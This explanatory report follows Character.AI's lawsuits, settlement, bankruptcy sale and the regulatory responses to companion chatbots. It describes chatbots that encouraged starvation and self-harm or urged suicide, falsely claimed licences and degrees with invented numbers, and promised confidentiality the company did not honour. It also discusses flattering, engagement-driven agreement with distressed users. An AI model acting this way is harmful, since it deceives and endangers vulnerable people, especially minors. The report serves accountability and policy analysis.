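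At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway therefore made no finding about how the chatbots affected Sewell or whether the company had designed them to agree with him.

### Settlement without a verdict

No court later made such a finding. On 7 January 2026, Law360 reported in *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. The Garcia and Texas cases were dismissed "with prejudice" in October 2026, so the families cannot bring the same claims again. The parties have not disclosed the settlement terms.

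Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is poor evidence of guilt or innocence. It also removed one of the best chances to see the company's internal records, which might have shown whether Character.AI knowingly used flattery to keep people talking.

### Kentucky's suit

The day after news of the settlement, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders in state court. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) accuses them of unfair and deceptive practices and of putting engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. Coleman alleges that Characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice without any professional degree. Pennsylvania has also sued over a false medical licence.

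In October 2026 Coleman's office released passages that had been blacked out. They include chats from 2025, after Garcia had sued. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes these chats, based on a Reuters report. One chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and encouraged them to starve. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre about a chatbot that had mocked them and urged them towards suicide.

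The first two replies endorse harmful thinking, though none of the three is flattering. One told a user who worried about their weight that their worst belief about themselves was right, and the other supported the plan of a user considering self-harm. These two replies fit Wright's warning about vulnerable users better than her explanation that people keep talking because agreement feels good. The abuse in the third case is more like the taunting of J.F. and may come from a Character imitating a fictional bully.

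If the email is authentic, the company had a written complaint about dangerous behaviour months before it restricted open-ended chat for minors. But Coleman's office chose the excerpts, and it doesn't give the ages of the people quoted, though it alleges that some of the users were children. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It put its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Character.AI files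 for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

The lawsuits were therefore only part of the stated reason. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Character.AI had millions of users but could not cover its costs. Wright may still be right about the profit motive, because a company that is losing money has a strong reason to try to keep its users longer. Users' attention may also have been worth more to investors and Google than the revenue from subscriptions.

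At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with an offer of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology with a separate $20 million bid, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters, calling some of the chatbots sexually exploitative.

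Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the platform. The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made naming the backer a condition of approving the bid. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

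The attorneys general of 41 states, including Kentucky, and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They had learned that it would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the draft agreement put no limit on how the buyer could use or resell this material. The states also argued that the platform could not lawfully be sold without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require.

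Character.AI replied on 2 December that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer. It said other users' chats would move with the platform so that they could keep using their accounts. This only partly meets the states' objection, because they wanted to protect anything a user wrote as a minor. Someone who was 15 in 2023, as J.F. was, is now an adult, and a child who registered with a false birth date may be listed as an adult in the company's records.

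As of 5 December, the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, who had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If he approves it, the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, Immersive Holdings LLC is next in line to buy the platform. The company said in October that it would shut the platform down if it found no buyer willing to run it.

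## How Character.AI and regulators responded

Character.AI changed its platform several times after Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over her son's death. It strengthened its warnings, showed a helpline to users who mentioned suicide, and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from chatting freely with Characters. Wright's argument about validation would call for Characters to agree with users less often, but none of these measures required that. Regulators have also focused on other problems, mainly false credentials, children's access and privacy.

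### Disclaimers

By January 2025, every Character.AI chat carried a notice that Characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. In the Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reproduced, a company spokesperson said Characters with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names also carried a warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

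These warnings respond to the complaint about false credentials, but they work only if users believe the warning over the Character. Wright described the same conflict when she called the platforms' terms and their self-declared experts "at odds". The therapist Character that Dupré tested denied running on Character.AI's service and added, "I am a real-life trained therapist." Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both families' lawsuits, told The New York Times that when a conversation contradicts the disclaimer, even people who are not especially vulnerable struggle to know which to believe.

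That spring, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), 22 organisations asked the FTC, state attorneys general and licensing boards to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Character.AI's most popular therapist character had logged more than 46 million interactions. Its special warning was in smaller type than its description, "I'm a licensed CBT therapist", and disappeared after the first few messages.

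The groups also created a "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester then told it they were glad to find a licensed therapist and asked for its licence details. The Character said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a number, which the testers could not find in the state social work board's register.

Users write the Characters, but in this test the company's model invented a qualification that the Character's creator had expressly ruled out. The tester's question assumed that the Character had a licence, so the model was partly agreeing with the tester. A less sycophantic model might therefore make fewer false claims about its qualifications, although this one may simply have been playing the role that the Character's name suggested.

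Even a disclaimer that everyone believed might not make bad advice less persuasive, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Crisis messages and parental controls

The company also added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention helpline when a chat refers to suicide or self-harm. This offers a better source of help in the situation Wright describes, when a vulnerable person says something dangerous. But the pop-up comes from the platform, and the Character can go on replying as before once the user closes it.

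The system also has to detect the danger. A filter for explicit mentions of suicide could miss a message like Sewell Setzer's last one, about coming home to the Character. It would be even less likely to flag J.F.'s complaints about his parents, which contained no crisis language.

In 2026 Character.AI announced further measures, including better access to mental health resources and closer monitoring of conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour Kentucky alleges and could not, which is consistent with real improvement. But one reporter's attempt cannot rule out rare failures, and in Hengesbach and Winters' tests some Characters gave good advice at first and abandoned it later in the conversation.

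Character.AI announced parental controls among other measures in December 2024, and two months later it still described them as planned. The controls can help parents who know their child uses the app, but Garcia says she did not know about the chatbots.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and that this limit would fall over time. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with Characters. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* quotes the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, calling the change "a bold step forward".

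Barring teenagers from talking to Characters was the company's most substantial response, because it kept the Characters from flattering them. The company gave up some of the engagement that Wright says drives its business, though by then it was facing several lawsuits. The restriction does not protect the isolated or mentally ill adults whom Wright also considers at risk, and by the company's own count most of its users were adults.

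Safeguards for teenagers depend on how well Character.AI can tell which users are teenagers. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company at first judged users' ages by the type of Character they chose to talk to. A spokesperson told Parvez, in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*, that users whose ages the company could not confirm with confidence had to pass a check by Persona, an outside verification company, before using adult features.

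A system like this may mistake a fifteen-year-old who likes the same Characters as most adults for an adult, or require an adult who likes cartoon heroes to prove their age. To measure its accuracy, a tester would have to count both kinds of error on accounts whose owners' ages are known.

In October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia called the restriction inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their objections: the restriction applies only to minors the company correctly identifies, users can get around it, and it does not cover the Stories feature. The attorneys general also pointed out that it was voluntary, so a buyer could reverse it. These are plausible ways for the restriction to fail, but they don't show how often it does.

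Removing teenagers from open-ended chat does not guarantee that they will be better off. Some may spend more time with friends, while others may move to a companion app with weaker checks or start confiding in ChatGPT. They could also still read their old chats, including everything a Character had said about their parents. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers before and after the change to find out which outcome was more common.

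### The shortage of therapists

Character.AI mostly defended itself as entertainment. Chelsea Harrison, its head of communications, said people used it to write stories, role-play and explore new worlds. Other defenders of chatbots go further and argue that people need help and cannot get it from humans. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah, told The New York Times that he could help at most 40 people a week in one-hour sessions. He thought chatbots still needed human supervision to conduct therapy, but warned against letting regulation hold back innovation.

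The Week describes Kristen Johansson, who turned to ChatGPT after her therapist stopped taking insurance and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. Wright told Scientific American that providers say they are discouraged from accepting insurance, which adds to the shortage. Wright and Hatch agree that technology should help, but Wright wants evidence that a product is safe and effective before people rely on it as therapy.

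The shortage is a good reason to build chatbots that can help, but a weaker reason to accept the existing ones. A chatbot's mistakes can also reach more people. A therapist with poor judgement can mislead 40 people a week, whereas a flaw in Character.AI's model could affect every therapist Character that runs on it. Character.AI also cannot easily cite the shortage in its defence while telling users to treat everything its Characters say as fiction.

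### False titles, the FTC and the states

Wright doubted that companies would fix these problems on their own, so she told Scientific American that the APA would prefer a federal law. Such a law could limit addictive design, protect personal information and make companies report how often they detect suicidal thoughts. It would also stop them from calling a chatbot a psychologist or therapist. She separately supported robust age verification and hoped that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate chatbots built for mental health care.

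The ban on false titles has received the most official attention. In December 2024 Evans wrote to the FTC on the APA's behalf that chatbots posing as humans and licensed professionals fell squarely within its mission to stop deception. In February 2025 the FTC fined DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and barred it from making that claim. A Character with an invented licence presents a similar problem. Excessive agreement is harder to treat as deception, because the chatbot may not have said anything false about itself.

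In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they made money from engagement and how they tested for harm to children. The answers could provide direct evidence for the claim Wright gave the least support for, that companies make chatbots agreeable to keep people using them. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies. It did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the inquiry need not lead to a case.

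The FTC opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in summer 2026 under its general consumer-protection law. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not named every company or described the conduct they were examining, so the investigation may have little to do with companion chatbots.

States moved faster. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars licensed therapists from using AI for treatment decisions or to communicate with clients, and bars companies from advertising chatbots as therapy unless a licensed professional is involved. Nevada also restricted AI therapy, and Utah requires AI mental health tools to disclose that users are talking to a machine. These laws could stop companies from marketing an app as a therapist, but they would do much less about a Character that plays a friend and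 tells a teenager that his parents are ruining his life.

Pennsylvania used an older law against Character.AI. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state's medical board accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a chatbot with about 45,500 user interactions, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

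The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication might help, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London and, when asked, said she was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that the state says is not valid.

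The board does not have to prove that Emilie hurt anyone, because the state's Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof of individual injury. The court can therefore rule without deciding whether the chats caused harm, the question the families' lawsuits left unresolved. A win for the board would not establish that Emilie gave bad advice or agreed with users too readily.

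Other states had been negotiating safety terms with Character.AI but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that these states attached Pennsylvania's petition to a notice listing nine conditions for any buyer. One condition was removing Characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, which Wright had asked platforms to do almost two years earlier.

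### Wright's other proposals

Character.AI made some progress on age verification by introducing checks along with its restriction on minors. The attorneys general want any buyer to do more than ask for a date of birth. They still called the restriction voluntary in October 2026, so evidently no federal requirement was behind it.

Limits on addictive design have advanced less. The consumer groups that tested Character.AI were still getting emails from therapist Characters eighteen days after they stopped chatting, and the messages featured ten Characters. The states' conditions for a buyer, as Bot Mutiny lists them, don't cover flattery or emails like these. A North Carolina bill introduced in March 2025 would require safeguards against emotional dependence, but it was still pending when Parvez wrote about it.

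In 2025 a group of attorneys general urged the industry to deal with "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such outputs are harder to write a rule for than licence numbers, which a regulator can check in a minute, because "you are right to be angry" may be good support for one user and dangerous for another. A law could instead require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results, which would fit the audit and disclosure requirements Wright proposed.

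Wright pointed out that chatbot companies do not have the confidentiality duties that bind therapists, but the Characters told users otherwise. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes one that posed as a therapist and promised that whatever a tester shared "stays just between you and me". According to the consumer groups, the company's privacy policy allowed it to use chats for training and marketing.

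The bankruptcy made this a practical problem because the chats were among the assets for sale. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected users' information. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect users' privacy. The order gives users some protection in this case, but Wright wanted a rule for the whole industry.

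California has adopted part of Wright's reporting proposal. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires companies to report annually from July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services. Wright also wanted companies to report known suicide attempts and deaths. The referral figures will need careful reading, because a company that gets better at spotting distress will report more referrals even if its users are no worse off. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the law also lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. New York and Connecticut also have companion chatbot laws.

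FDA review is still mostly planned for future products. Wright says the agency should oversee apps that claim to treat a mental disorder, but many avoid oversight by stating in the fine print that they offer no treatment. An FDA advisory committee discussed AI mental health tools for nine hours on 6 November 2025. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, urged the agency to require randomised trials. The FDA had issued no guidance when Parvez wrote.

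Stricter review could make a product like Therabot safer to recommend, but it would not by itself cover a platform that calls its Characters fiction. Wright expects people to keep seeking emotional support from chatbots even if states crack down on therapy apps. Many of them will use general chatbots and companions that nobody has approved for that purpose, so it will still matter how readily those products agree with distressed users.
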